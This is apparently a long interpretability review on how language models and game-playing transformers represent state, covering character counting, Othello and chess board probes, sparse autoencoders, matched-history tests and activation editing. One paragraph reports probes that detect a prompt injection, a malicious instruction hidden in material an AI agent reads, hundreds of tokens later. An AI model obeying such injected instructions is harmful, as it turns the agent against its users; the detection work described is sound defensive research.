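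| Token | Four | score | and | seven | years | ago | our | line break | fathers | brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 0 | 7 | 15 |

After "our", six characters remain on the line, but a space and "fathers" would take eight. The count of characters used so far grows with every word and resets at the line break, while the line width is fixed for the document. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. Neither number appears in the input, since tokens do not come with their lengths.

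The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. Tokens average about four characters, so the number of tokens since the break should already predict the character count fairly well, which makes the high R² less impressive. Probes trained to choose the exact count were typically off by about five characters.

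How the model encodes the count also matters for a time-course test. The researchers found ten features that respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. As a line grows, each feature's activation rises and then falls. Someone who followed only one feature might mistake it for a temporary signal, although together the ten represent the count throughout the line. The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions.

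These six dimensions affect the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues took a text that stopped 42 characters into a line and replaced the activations in these dimensions with their average for other character counts. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions greatly affected predictions only where a line break came next.

The model recomputes the count at each position. Several attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each draw information from selected earlier positions, attend to the last line break. Together they estimate the number of tokens since then, multiply it by the average token length, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine this estimate. The readout can therefore follow the update rule even though the model does not get the count simply by adding each token's length to the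 previous count.

A token that should hardly matter can disrupt the process. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark where to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length, some of the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model became much less likely to predict the next line break. Of the 180 two-character insertions they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that were seriously disruptive were mostly symbols from code.

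### Board features found without labels

To run a time-course test, a researcher must know which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and made little progress, partly because they did not distinguish the character count from the line width. They learned which quantities the model represented separately by examining features learned without labels.

The true state of a board game is known, so researchers can check how well such features match it. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 sparse autoencoders on a chess model and over 500 on Othello-GPT, and evaluated them with two measures. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detects each board property, such as a knight on f3, and averaged the resulting F1 scores. For reconstruction, they rebuilt the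 whole board from features that are at least 95% reliable when active, and calculated the F1 score of the result.

| Measure | Sparse autoencoder, random network | Sparse autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

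The features together recover most of the board, but few of them match one piece on one square. (The Othello coverage may be an underestimate. Cao and colleagues note that the scoring method divides by 192 properties, of which only 128 can count, so the maximum is 0.667. By that standard 0.52 would become 0.78.)

A reliable feature may respond only to a particular arrangement of pieces. If a black disc stays in place while its neighbours change, one such feature may switch off and another switch on. The readout from a single feature would then not persist, although the features as a group still represented the disc. Karvonen and colleagues did not follow features through games in this way. They recorded activations only immediately before White's moves, to avoid complications from the mine/theirs coding.

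Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, do relate features to change. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of their own Othello-GPT, picked out the best features for disc colour, and counted which squares those features were about. In the first layer these were mainly corners and edges, and in some later layers more were central. They interpret this as a progression from static attributes, such as the shape of the board, to changing discs. But the colour of a corner disc is still a property of the current game. A corner disc can't be flipped, so its colour depends only on who played it, and an early layer can get that from the move list without working out any flips.

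Du and colleagues also report features for "stable" discs, which nobody can flip for the rest of the game. These features varied with the autoencoder's random starting point, and the researchers acknowledge that the features may only reflect combinations of edges and corners. The labels are another reason for doubt, because the researchers count any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, although White can sometimes flip a black disc beside a white corner.

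### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

A standard sparse autoencoder learns its features by minimising

Σ ( ‖x(t) − D f(t)‖² + λ R(f(t)) ),

where the sum runs over all positions t. Here x(t) is the activation vector, f(t) lists how active each feature is, D contains the feature directions, R penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each term involves only one position, so shuffling the positions would not change the total. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that minimising this sum amounts to assuming that the features at each position are independent draws from the same distribution.

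This assumption does not hold for language models. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the preceding 500 positions could account for up to 80% of the variation in the current activations. Describing the activations also takes more dimensions later in a text, but a standard autoencoder is built to use about the same number of features at every position.

Even under this assumption, a standard autoencoder can find a feature that stays active for as long as the lamp is on, if the network writes the lamp's state at every position. But the training objective does not reward continuity over time, so it does not favor that feature over several that each represent the lamp's state in a different context.

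Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation vector into two parts. An attention step predicts as much of the current vector as possible from earlier ones, and a sparse autoencoder encodes the remainder. They tested it on Google's Gemma 2 model and scored, from 0 to 1, how similar each part was to the slowly and quickly varying components of the activations.

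| Features | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard sparse autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In 50 short stories with clear boundaries between events, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. Standard autoencoders showed little of this structure.

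However, the split does not separate state variables from fixed attributes. When a T turns the lamp off, the lamp's new state is new information, and it becomes predictable during the Ns that follow. The lamp's colour is also new information when the text first mentions it and becomes predictable afterwards.

### A timescale for each feature

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn how long to last. If a(t) is a feature's activation from the current token alone, its persistent value is

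h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t),

where λ is now a number between 0 and 0.999 that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. When the feature receives no new activation, its value halves in about 7 tokens if λ is 0.9, and in about 690 if λ is 0.999.

In Gemma 2 and a smaller model, most features were fast and a few were slow. The fast ones often responded to particular letters or word fragments, and the slow ones to broad subjects. The researchers joined exam questions from different subjects into long texts and trained probes to identify the current subject. Probes using the slowest features did nearly as well as probes using features chosen with subject labels.

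Slow features also retained signs of a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues trained probes at the end of the suspect passage and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast features were the most accurate at first but then fell towards chance, while slow features kept more of the signal. Whether a text has contained an injection, like whether the lamp has ever been on, is a question about the past. Its answer changes at most once, so a slowly fading signal can approximate it for a while.

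The same mechanism cannot track a toggled lamp from the Ts alone. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 at each T and 0 at each N, with λ = 0.9. Through TNNT, its persistent value is 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.173. The value fades while the lamp stays on, then more than doubles when the lamp goes off. To track the lamp, the effect of each T would have to depend on the lamp's previous state, but every T adds the same amount. A feature active at every position where the lamp is on would track it better, but then the network has already computed the lamp's state, and the averaging only delays the readout.

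Timescale is therefore not evidence for or against a state variable. The topic of an article can persist for thousands of tokens, yet a reader can usually recognise it from any one paragraph without knowing what the topic was before. The character count is a state variable, yet it changes with almost every token. The lamp's state would change quickly in a text with a T at every other token and slowly in one with a T every thousand tokens, although the update rule is the same in both.

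## Comparing histories that lead to the same state or to different ones

The matched-history test compares a readout across several histories, while a time-course test follows it through one. If the readout represents the current state, it should be the same across histories that end in the same state and differ between similar histories that end in different states.

If a feature has the same value after different histories that lead to the same state, that is evidence that it isn't just a record of the input, because a list of the tokens would differ between those histories. The feature should also differ between histories that lead to different states, which is evidence that it isn't too coarse a summary to be the state. In Othello, a record of which squares are occupied is the same for all histories that lead to the same board, but it is also the same for boards that differ only in the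 colours of the discs. A fixed attribute, such as the lamp's colour, fails the second test too, because it stays the same when the state changes.

Similar predictions after two histories are weak evidence by themselves that a network has learned that the histories lead to the same state. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny transformer to solve a sliding puzzle. They grouped histories together when the network's predictions for the rest of the sequence were nearly identical. Before training, almost all histories formed one group because the network chose its moves nearly at random after any history. The histories split into separate groups early in training, and many of these groups merged again later.

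Researchers can compare the network's predictions, a probe's readout or the activations as a whole, and the results can differ.

### The same board in different states

In chess, different move orders often lead to the same arrangement of pieces. In all four pairs below, the pieces end up on the same squares with White to move.

| First history | Second history | Difference in state |
|---|---|---|
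| 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 | 1.c4 Nf6 2.d4 e6 | none |
| 1.e4 e6 2.e5 d5 | 1.e4 d5 2.e5 e6 | en passant |
| 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Ng1 Nb8 | 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8 | castling rights |
| 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 | 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 | move counter for draws |

A pawn that has just advanced two squares can be captured "en passant", as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. In the second row, White's pawn on e5 can capture the pawn on d5 this way after the first history, but the chance has passed after the second. In the third row, neither player can castle after the second history because both kings have moved and returned. In the fourth, the difference is the number of moves since the last pawn move or capture (two after the first history, zero after the second), which determines when a player can claim a draw.

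Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, describe a chess state with 75 labels: 64 for the squares, one for the side to move, four for castling rights, two for en passant and four for two move counters. The labels leave out earlier positions, which matter because repeating a position can lead to a draw. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a chess-playing network information about repetition, castling rights and the draw counter, since positions that look identical can differ in all three.

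A wrong definition of the state can make a correct representation fail the comparison. If a researcher defines the state as only the contents of the 64 squares, a network that correctly represents castling rights will seem to represent the same state in two different ways on the third pair. If the definition includes the current move number, histories of different lengths never share a state, and a network that doesn't represent the number will seem to merge different states, even though the move number doesn't affect which moves are legal. The right definition depends on what the network has to predict, as the theory of causal states implies.

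The third pair also shows why a test may have to look several moves ahead. The legal next moves are the same after both histories, because a knight and a bishop still stand between White's king and rook. The legal moves can first differ at White's third move from there. For example, after 4.Nf3 Nc6 5.Bc4 Bc5, White can castle in one game but not in the other.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues built two tests of a network's outputs on such longer continuations. To illustrate the weakness of next-move tests, they use a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, where players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A network that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 squares high, its predictions are still legal in more than 99% of states.

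Their tests use the boundary between two states, the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. The castling sequence above belongs to the boundary of the third chess pair. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01, a threshold the researchers chose.

The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one history and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the network accepts all 30 and 0 if it rejects any. The compression precision is the average score over many pairs.

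The distinction test takes histories h₁ and h₂ that lead to different states s₁ and s₂. Let L(s) be the legal continuations from state s, and A(h) the continuations the network accepts after history h. If B is the true boundary and B′ is the boundary implied by what the network accepts, then

recall = |B ∩ (A(h₁) \ A(h₂))| / |B|,

precision = |B′ ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B′|.

Recall is the share of true differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

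### Taxi rides, Othello and seating puzzles

In the taxi experiments, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues trained separate networks on shortest routes, on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and on random routes. Nearly 100% of each network's top predictions were legal turns, and the network trained on shortest routes without traffic found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations. They also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT.

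| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random routes separated different states almost perfectly, but in half the cases it failed to treat histories that led to the same state alike. When the researchers looked only one move ahead, its compression precision, the share of same-state cases it treated alike, was 1.00.

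The networks with low scores also made more errors when some moves were replaced with random legal ones. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves, the share of valid rides from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-route network still produced 97% valid rides when they replaced half the moves. For Othello, replacing 10% of moves reduced the championship network's share of valid games to 5%, while the synthetic network's share was 97%.

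Some of the low distinction scores may have little to do with how well the network tracks the state. A network trained on shortest routes should give legal detours a low probability, so it will reject many legal continuations even if its map is perfect. This objection applies less to compression, because such a network could still choose the same route after two histories that lead to the same state. In championship Othello, however, the causal state may also include information about the players, which would justify different predictions for the same board. These explanations fit the detour results less well, because there the networks made illegal moves.

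The compression score is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 30 moves each give 900 chances to fail. If each move had only a 1 in 1,300 chance of failure, independent of the others, half of all pairs would score 0.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to eight language models, including GPT-4, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Across the eight models, compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 and distinction recall from 0.18 to 0.57. The test checked five possible continuations per pair of histories and again allowed no disagreement. If a model judged 16% of continuations wrongly, at random, its judgements after two histories that lead to the same state would match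 on all five in only about 21% of cases. GPT-4's compression score could therefore reflect unreliable reasoning as well as a failure to recognise equal states.

### When the readout agrees but the outputs differ

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the compression test on the random-route taxi network and also decoded the intersection reached at the end of each history. The decoded intersection was correct for both histories in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. They then moved the destination farther away without changing the routes taken so far. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the decoded intersection was still correct for both histories in 99.8% of cases.

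The failures must therefore arise later, during the continuations. The network represents 4,516 intersections with overlapping directions whose variation lies mostly in 244 dimensions. Long rides that are still far from their destination are rare in training, and on these rides the signal for the true intersection weakens. Another intersection's direction can then become the most active and lead to an illegal move. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct direction after every move, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, so a weak position signal explains some of the failures, but a large share remained.

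The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the network's rides contained many impossible streets. When they added random errors to correct rides at the same rate as the network's errors, they obtained a much better map, so random errors could not explain the impossible streets. Beckmann and colleagues found that the errors are not random. In rides they generated, long and distant situations made up 5.4% of all states but 57.4% of the failures. A network with an accurate map can therefore still make systematic errors.

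Their defence does not apply to the other taxi networks. For the random-route network, the readout was at least 90% accurate at 99.6% of intersections. It was that accurate at 12.7% of intersections for the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% for the one trained with traffic.

### Searching for histories that fail

A random sample of histories can miss the ones on which a network fails. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for such failures in chess. An attacking program plays White and makes only legal moves, while the network plays Black. The attack succeeds if the network's top prediction is ever an illegal move, so the test needs no probability threshold. The strongest attack chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

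Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, using six sets of random or real games and four training objectives. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest sets made legal predictions 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Every network was vulnerable to attack. The table gives the attacks' success rates against two networks trained to predict the next token, each over 1,000 openings. In the last column, the openings are 60 random legal moves instead of familiar openings.

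| How White chooses moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, unfamiliar openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% | 39% | 86% |
| To make a board probe wrong | 54% | 6% | 25% |

The network trained on human games seems much less likely to fail as long as play stays close to such games. Some other networks, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves at once, suddenly became unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the longest length in training. This suggests they would treat the same position differently depending on how many moves preceded it, which is a failure of agreement.

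The last row of the table concerns a linear probe for the board. Moves chosen to mislead the probe were less effective than random moves at making the network predict an illegal move. Even when this attack succeeded, the network's illegal move was legal on the probe's board in only 14% of cases for the first network and 19% for the second. The researchers also calculated which change to the activations would improve the probe's board and which would improve the next-token prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular.

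Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes decode have little or no causal role in most of the networks, but they probed only the last layer. Karvonen's chess probes were most accurate in earlier layers, and edits based on such probes changed which moves the network made. A network could use the board in its middle layers and still retain a copy of it in the last layer.

### Predicting the exact state

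In their May 2026 benchmark, Walker and Lyons train networks to output the state, which avoids the question of how to read it out. The network must predict all 75 labels after every move, and one wrong label makes the whole state count as wrong. A network with a perfect score would pass both halves of the matched-history test. A network that is right on 99% of typical positions gets both members of a typical matched pair right at least 98% of the time.

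They trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on ten million human games, then tested them on new human games and on random legal ones. With about 40 million parameters, all four got between 99.95% and 99.99% of states right in human games. On random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones, the networks got between 96.60% and 99.03% right. Random games usually last longer, and at full length the best network reached about 80%. One recurrent network came second on the shortened random games, with 98.71%, and last on the full ones, with 61.19%.

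Human games and short games therefore hide tracking errors. The benchmark measures what a network can learn when the training data include the state, so it cannot show whether a network trained only to predict moves would represent the same state or use it.

### Learning new tasks from the state

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) apply both halves of the test to learning. They assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a network on a small set of histories with these labels. They repeat this with many random labellings and compare the network's predictions on new histories. If the network generalises by state, two histories that lead to the same state should get the same prediction each time ("respecting state"), and histories that lead to different states should not consistently get the same prediction ("distinguishing state").

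The table gives results for Othello and for a world where an agent moves along a line of five positions. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Network | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on next tokens | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
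| LSTM, trained on next tokens | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training the transformer to predict Othello moves did not make it treat move sequences that reach the same board more alike, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing sequences that reach different boards. The researchers attribute much of this to networks grouping boards by their legal next moves. All the networks they tested gave more similar predictions for different boards with the same legal next moves than for boards with different ones. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board, the incorrect boards often still had the correct set of legal moves. This grouping is too coarse to capture the state, since boards with the same legal moves now can allow different moves later.

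They found a similar weakness in a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits, where the state combines fixed attributes (the masses) with changing positions and velocities. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). But when it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force on five samples of solar systems, its predictions fitted five different formulas, none of them Newton's law.

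These results concern how a network generalises, which can differ from what it represents. Two Othello boards that differ in one disc share 63 squares. A network that stores each square separately will tend to extend a label from one board to the other, and so score lower on distinguishing states even if it represents both boards correctly. Beckmann and colleagues found something comparable in the taxi network. Intersections with the same legal moves had similar directions, but a readout could still tell them apart. The similarity even helped, because a network that confuses two such intersections will usually still make a legal move.

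### Comparing the activations themselves

Few studies compare activations directly across matched histories. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, using small transformers that find routes through graphs of 100 nodes. In the final layer, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compared a transformer trained to predict the next token with one trained to predict the next four.

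| Pairs of histories | Random graph, one token | Random graph, four tokens | Street map, one token | Street map, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, same next position | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Same goal, different next position | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Different goal, same next position | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Baseline | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Histories that share both parts of the state have the most similar activations, but the similarity is far from complete. Training the model to predict more tokens increases this similarity. On the random graph, it also makes the activations for different positions more alike, and the gap between the first two rows shrinks from 0.18 to 0.14. The extra training clearly improves both agreement within a state and distinction between states only on the street map, where the gap grows from 0.13 to 0.20.

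*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) instead compares sets of active MLP neurons. For two prompts that lead to the same state, it divides the number of neurons active in both by the number active in either. A separate measure for prompts that lead to different states was close to its maximum of 1 at every step. However, the networks in this study write out intermediate steps, so the neurons could partly reflect a state that is already in the text.

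A raw comparison can also miss a shared representation. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a transformer trained on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled square names. The network arranged the two boards alike, but along different directions. The board probes for the two versions had a similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After a rotation chosen to align them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes aligned in the same way.

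### State plus history

Even when the directions match, activations can differ because the network holds the state and also keeps extra history. Suppose that an activation vector is the sum of a part that depends only on the state, of length a, and a perpendicular part that depends on the history, of length b. If the history parts of two matched histories are perpendicular to each other, their cosine similarity is

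a² / (a² + b²).

A similarity of 0.29 would then mean that the squared length of the history part is about 2.4 times that of the state part. A linear probe that reads only the state part would still give the same answer for both. The figures from Zhong and colleagues are therefore compatible with a perfectly consistent representation of the state, but they do not establish one.

In practice, a transformer's activations will retain some information about the history beyond the current state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different histories almost never produce identical activations in a standard transformer, so nearly every network would fail a test that required identical vectors. Transformers also use their access to earlier tokens. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) found in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* that chess networks did worse with limited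 access to earlier moves, even though the current state and the next move determine the next state. The taxi network also computes its position partly from the positions it recorded at earlier tokens.

The reply requires showing that the probe isn't computing the state itself, since a probe powerful enough to replay the game would find the same agreement in a list of moves. Agreement is informative when the probe is simple, the same probe is used for both histories, and the agreement exceeds a baseline computed from the moves. The taxi readout is a good example of a simple probe, since it only compares the activations with the average for each intersection.

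Extra history can also carry information about something fixed, such as the players' skill. If one game reaches a chess position through strong play and another reaches the same position through blunders, a readout of the board should be the same for both games, but a readout of skill should differ.

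## Editing a represented state and checking the prediction

A probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but its accuracy does not show whether the network uses the board. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, the later layers could compute the output from another part of the activations. To test whether the network uses the represented state, a researcher edits it, keeps the input the same, and checks whether the prediction changes to match the edit.

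### One flipped disc

Suppose Black has opened with C4 and White is about to move. The left diagram shows the middle of the board, with White's legal moves marked x.

```
    b c d e f            b c d e f
3   . x . x .        3   . . . x .
4   . B B B .        4   x B W B x
5   . x B W .        5   . x B W .
6   . . . . .        6   . . x . .
```

  actual board         edited board
```

The edit has four steps:

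1. Run the network on the moves so far and choose a disc, here the black one on D4.
2. Change the activations at the latest move so that they represent D4 as white. In mine/theirs coding, the disc goes from "theirs" to "mine". The input is still the single token C4.
3. Work out the legal moves on the edited board, shown on the right. C3 is no longer legal, because there is no longer a black disc between it and E5. B4, D6 and F4 become legal, because a white disc on D4 can help outflank the black discs on C4, D5 and E4. C5 and E3 stay legal.
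4. Let the network finish its computation. If the edited board has N legal moves (here five), compare them with the network's N most probable moves. Count the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

The edit changes one disc, which should change the status of four other squares. Merely making the network more or less likely to play on D4 would not produce those four changes.

### Gradient edits and vector edits

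Li and colleagues introduced this test in 2022. They used their nonlinear probe to edit the activation vector x by gradient descent:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p(x) is the board the probe predicts, B′ is the edited board, L measures the mismatch between them, and α is the step size. The edit changes the activations while keeping the probe fixed, which is the reverse of ordinary probe training.

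Li, Viégas and Wattenberg edited only the latest position, but at several layers, and got the best results by starting at layer 4 and continuing to the last. An edit at a single layer tends not to last. In one example, the probe showed the disc in its original colour again one layer after the edit, and the new colour lasted only after they edited later layers too. They explain that the earlier positions still contain unedited information, which attention brings into later layers. Starting at the deepest layers also failed, because too few layers remained to compute the new legal moves.

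In 2023, Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with one addition per layer:

x ← x + α v,

where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square. The table gives the average number of errors per position, with 1,000 positions in each test.

| Test | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a possible board | 2.68 | 0.12 | |
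| Flip a disc, giving an impossible board | 2.59 | 0.06 | |
| Flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues' comparison | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 | 1.99 | | 0.11 |

The two lists of moves have the same length, so every illegal move included means a legal move left out, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of positions had none. The "no edit" column doesn't test the effect of an arbitrary disturbance, but such a disturbance would hardly ever produce exactly the right set of moves.

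Late in the game, Othello-GPT sometimes predicts the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probe can read the full board. The last row shows that the edits still work in these cases, so the network continues to use its board representation even if it also has shortcuts.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which discs a prediction depends on. They took the network's top move, edited each square in turn, and measured how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move would flip several discs in a line, only the disc next to the played square mattered. This matches the rules. In the row W B B B followed by an empty square, White can play on the empty square. Changing the nearest black disc to white would leave the move nothing to outflank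 in that row, but if only the middle one were changed, the move would still outflank the nearest disc.

### Accurate readouts that edits cannot steer

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited a network's activations one layer at a time. They ran the network on one of two possible next moves in a game, then edited the activations to represent the board that the other move would have produced. If the network uses the board representation at the edited layer, its predictions should become similar to those after the other move. This happened mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the board can be decoded there with 99.5% accuracy using a linear probe.

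Brodjian and colleagues found the same pattern in their own Othello network and tested a possible explanation. When they stopped each position from attending to earlier ones in the last two of the eight layers, the predictions hardly got worse, but doing this from the fifth layer onward made them clearly worse. The network therefore seems to assemble the board by about the fifth layer and then compute the legal moves from it. The board can still be read from the last layers, but the network may no longer be using it there.

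A failed edit can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer. Hazineh and colleagues also found that a one-layer network encodes the board but does not respond to edits, and they conclude that it does not use the board to choose moves. But only a linear step follows that layer, and a linear step could not compute the legal moves from an edited board, so the failed edits do not settle the question. Their failed edits late in the game are also inconclusive, because Nanda and colleagues succeeded at that stage by editing several layers.

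The token position of the edit also matters. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked language models to count identical items. A linear probe at the final token could recover the count in all six models whose activations they examined, but editing the count there along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at every item position, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the models. The other three did not respond to either edit.

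### A probe made of squares and colours

A linear probe for the Othello board learns 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead learn a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of the three states (mine, theirs and empty). A linear map turns the activations into a matrix B, and the score for state c on square s is

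r(s)ᵀ B f(c).

Flipping a disc means adding r(s) (f(new) − f(old))ᵀ to B and converting this change back into a change in the activations. The probe reads the board with 99% accuracy, using 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. Edits based on either probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several discs at once.

These results somewhat overstate how well the edits work, because the researchers tried ten edit strengths for each disc, in every combination, separately for each test position. Brodjian and colleagues instead used the same strength for all positions in a test. Their linear edits removed about 70% of the error in the whole prediction when they flipped one disc to reach a possible board, but only 51% when they flipped two.

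The new probe also separates the layout of the board, which is a fixed attribute, from the discs on it, which are state variables. The square vectors are the same in every game, while B changes with the moves. Squares that are close together on the board tend to have similar vectors. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than for probes trained on artificial activations. The edits test only whether the network uses the discs. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself represents the board as products of square and colour vectors.

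### Impossible boards

The edited board in the D4 example cannot occur in a real game, because after one move there are always four black discs and one white, and the edited board has three black and two white. Impossible boards are common in these tests. Brodjian and colleagues flipped one disc in each of 1,000 positions reached after 20 moves, then searched for a legal game leading to each edited board. They found one for 441 of the boards, proved that none exists for 555, and could not settle the other four.

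The edits worked about equally well on possible and impossible boards. On the researchers' scale from −1 (original board) to +1 (edited board), linear edits scored +0.79 on possible boards and +0.84 on impossible ones. Li and colleagues' results were similar, with even fewer errors on impossible boards.

Some edits produce an impossible board, one that no legal list of moves leads to. If the network's predictions match such a board, that helps to rule out the possibility that it predicts moves directly from a stored list of earlier moves. Editing a stored list might work by making it resemble the record of a different game, but no legal game has a record that leads to an impossible board. The network must have combined the edited disc with the other discs in an arrangement that never occurred in training. Failure on an impossible board would be harder to interpret, because the network never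 had to predict moves for one.

### Activations outside their normal range

Even when the edited board is possible, the edited activations may be unlike any that a real game produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats this difference as harmless if it lies in directions that the later layers ignore, but "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output after the edit.

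Suppose that activations along the lamp direction normally lie between −1 and 1, and that one neuron responds only to values above 5. An edit that adds 6 would activate this neuron. If the neuron happened to make the report "on" more likely, the edit would produce the intended report through a mechanism that no real sequence uses. This is a serious problem when there are only two possible reports, but less so in Othello, where a hidden pathway would have to get a whole set of legal moves right by accident.

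*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason. Researchers can at least check whether an edit is extreme. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), edited activations in Google's Gemma 3 pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99) and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, which is about the normal variation in length between inputs. Edits one token later disturbed the activations about as much but did not have the same effect on the model's stated confidence in its answer, so a general disturbance cannot explain the result. These measures would still miss a small edit in a direction that never varies on real inputs.

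### Swapping activations between real histories

Researchers can copy activations from another real input with a matched history instead of constructing new ones. For example, the lamp is on after TNN and off after NNN. If a researcher replaces the final activations of TNN with those of NNN, the network should predict the report "off". NTN also leaves the lamp on, so copying its final activations into TNN serves as a control and should not change the prediction.

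A swap also transfers everything else that differs between the two histories. Besides the lamp's current state, TNN and NNN differ in the number of Ts and in whether the lamp has ever been on. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes that replacing all the activations at a position can show where the network carries important information, but not which feature matters. Swapping only the part that a probe reads is more specific, but it can produce a combination of activations that no real input would. Even a complete swap puts natural activations next to positions from a different history.

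The effect of a swap can also depend on which output is measured. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compares pairs of histories of an AI agent working with files, one in which a particular file is locked and one in which it is not. The researchers copied activations from the locked version at various places and measured how much of the difference in output this reproduced. The two outputs were how likely the agent was to move the file and its answer to a direct question about the file's state.

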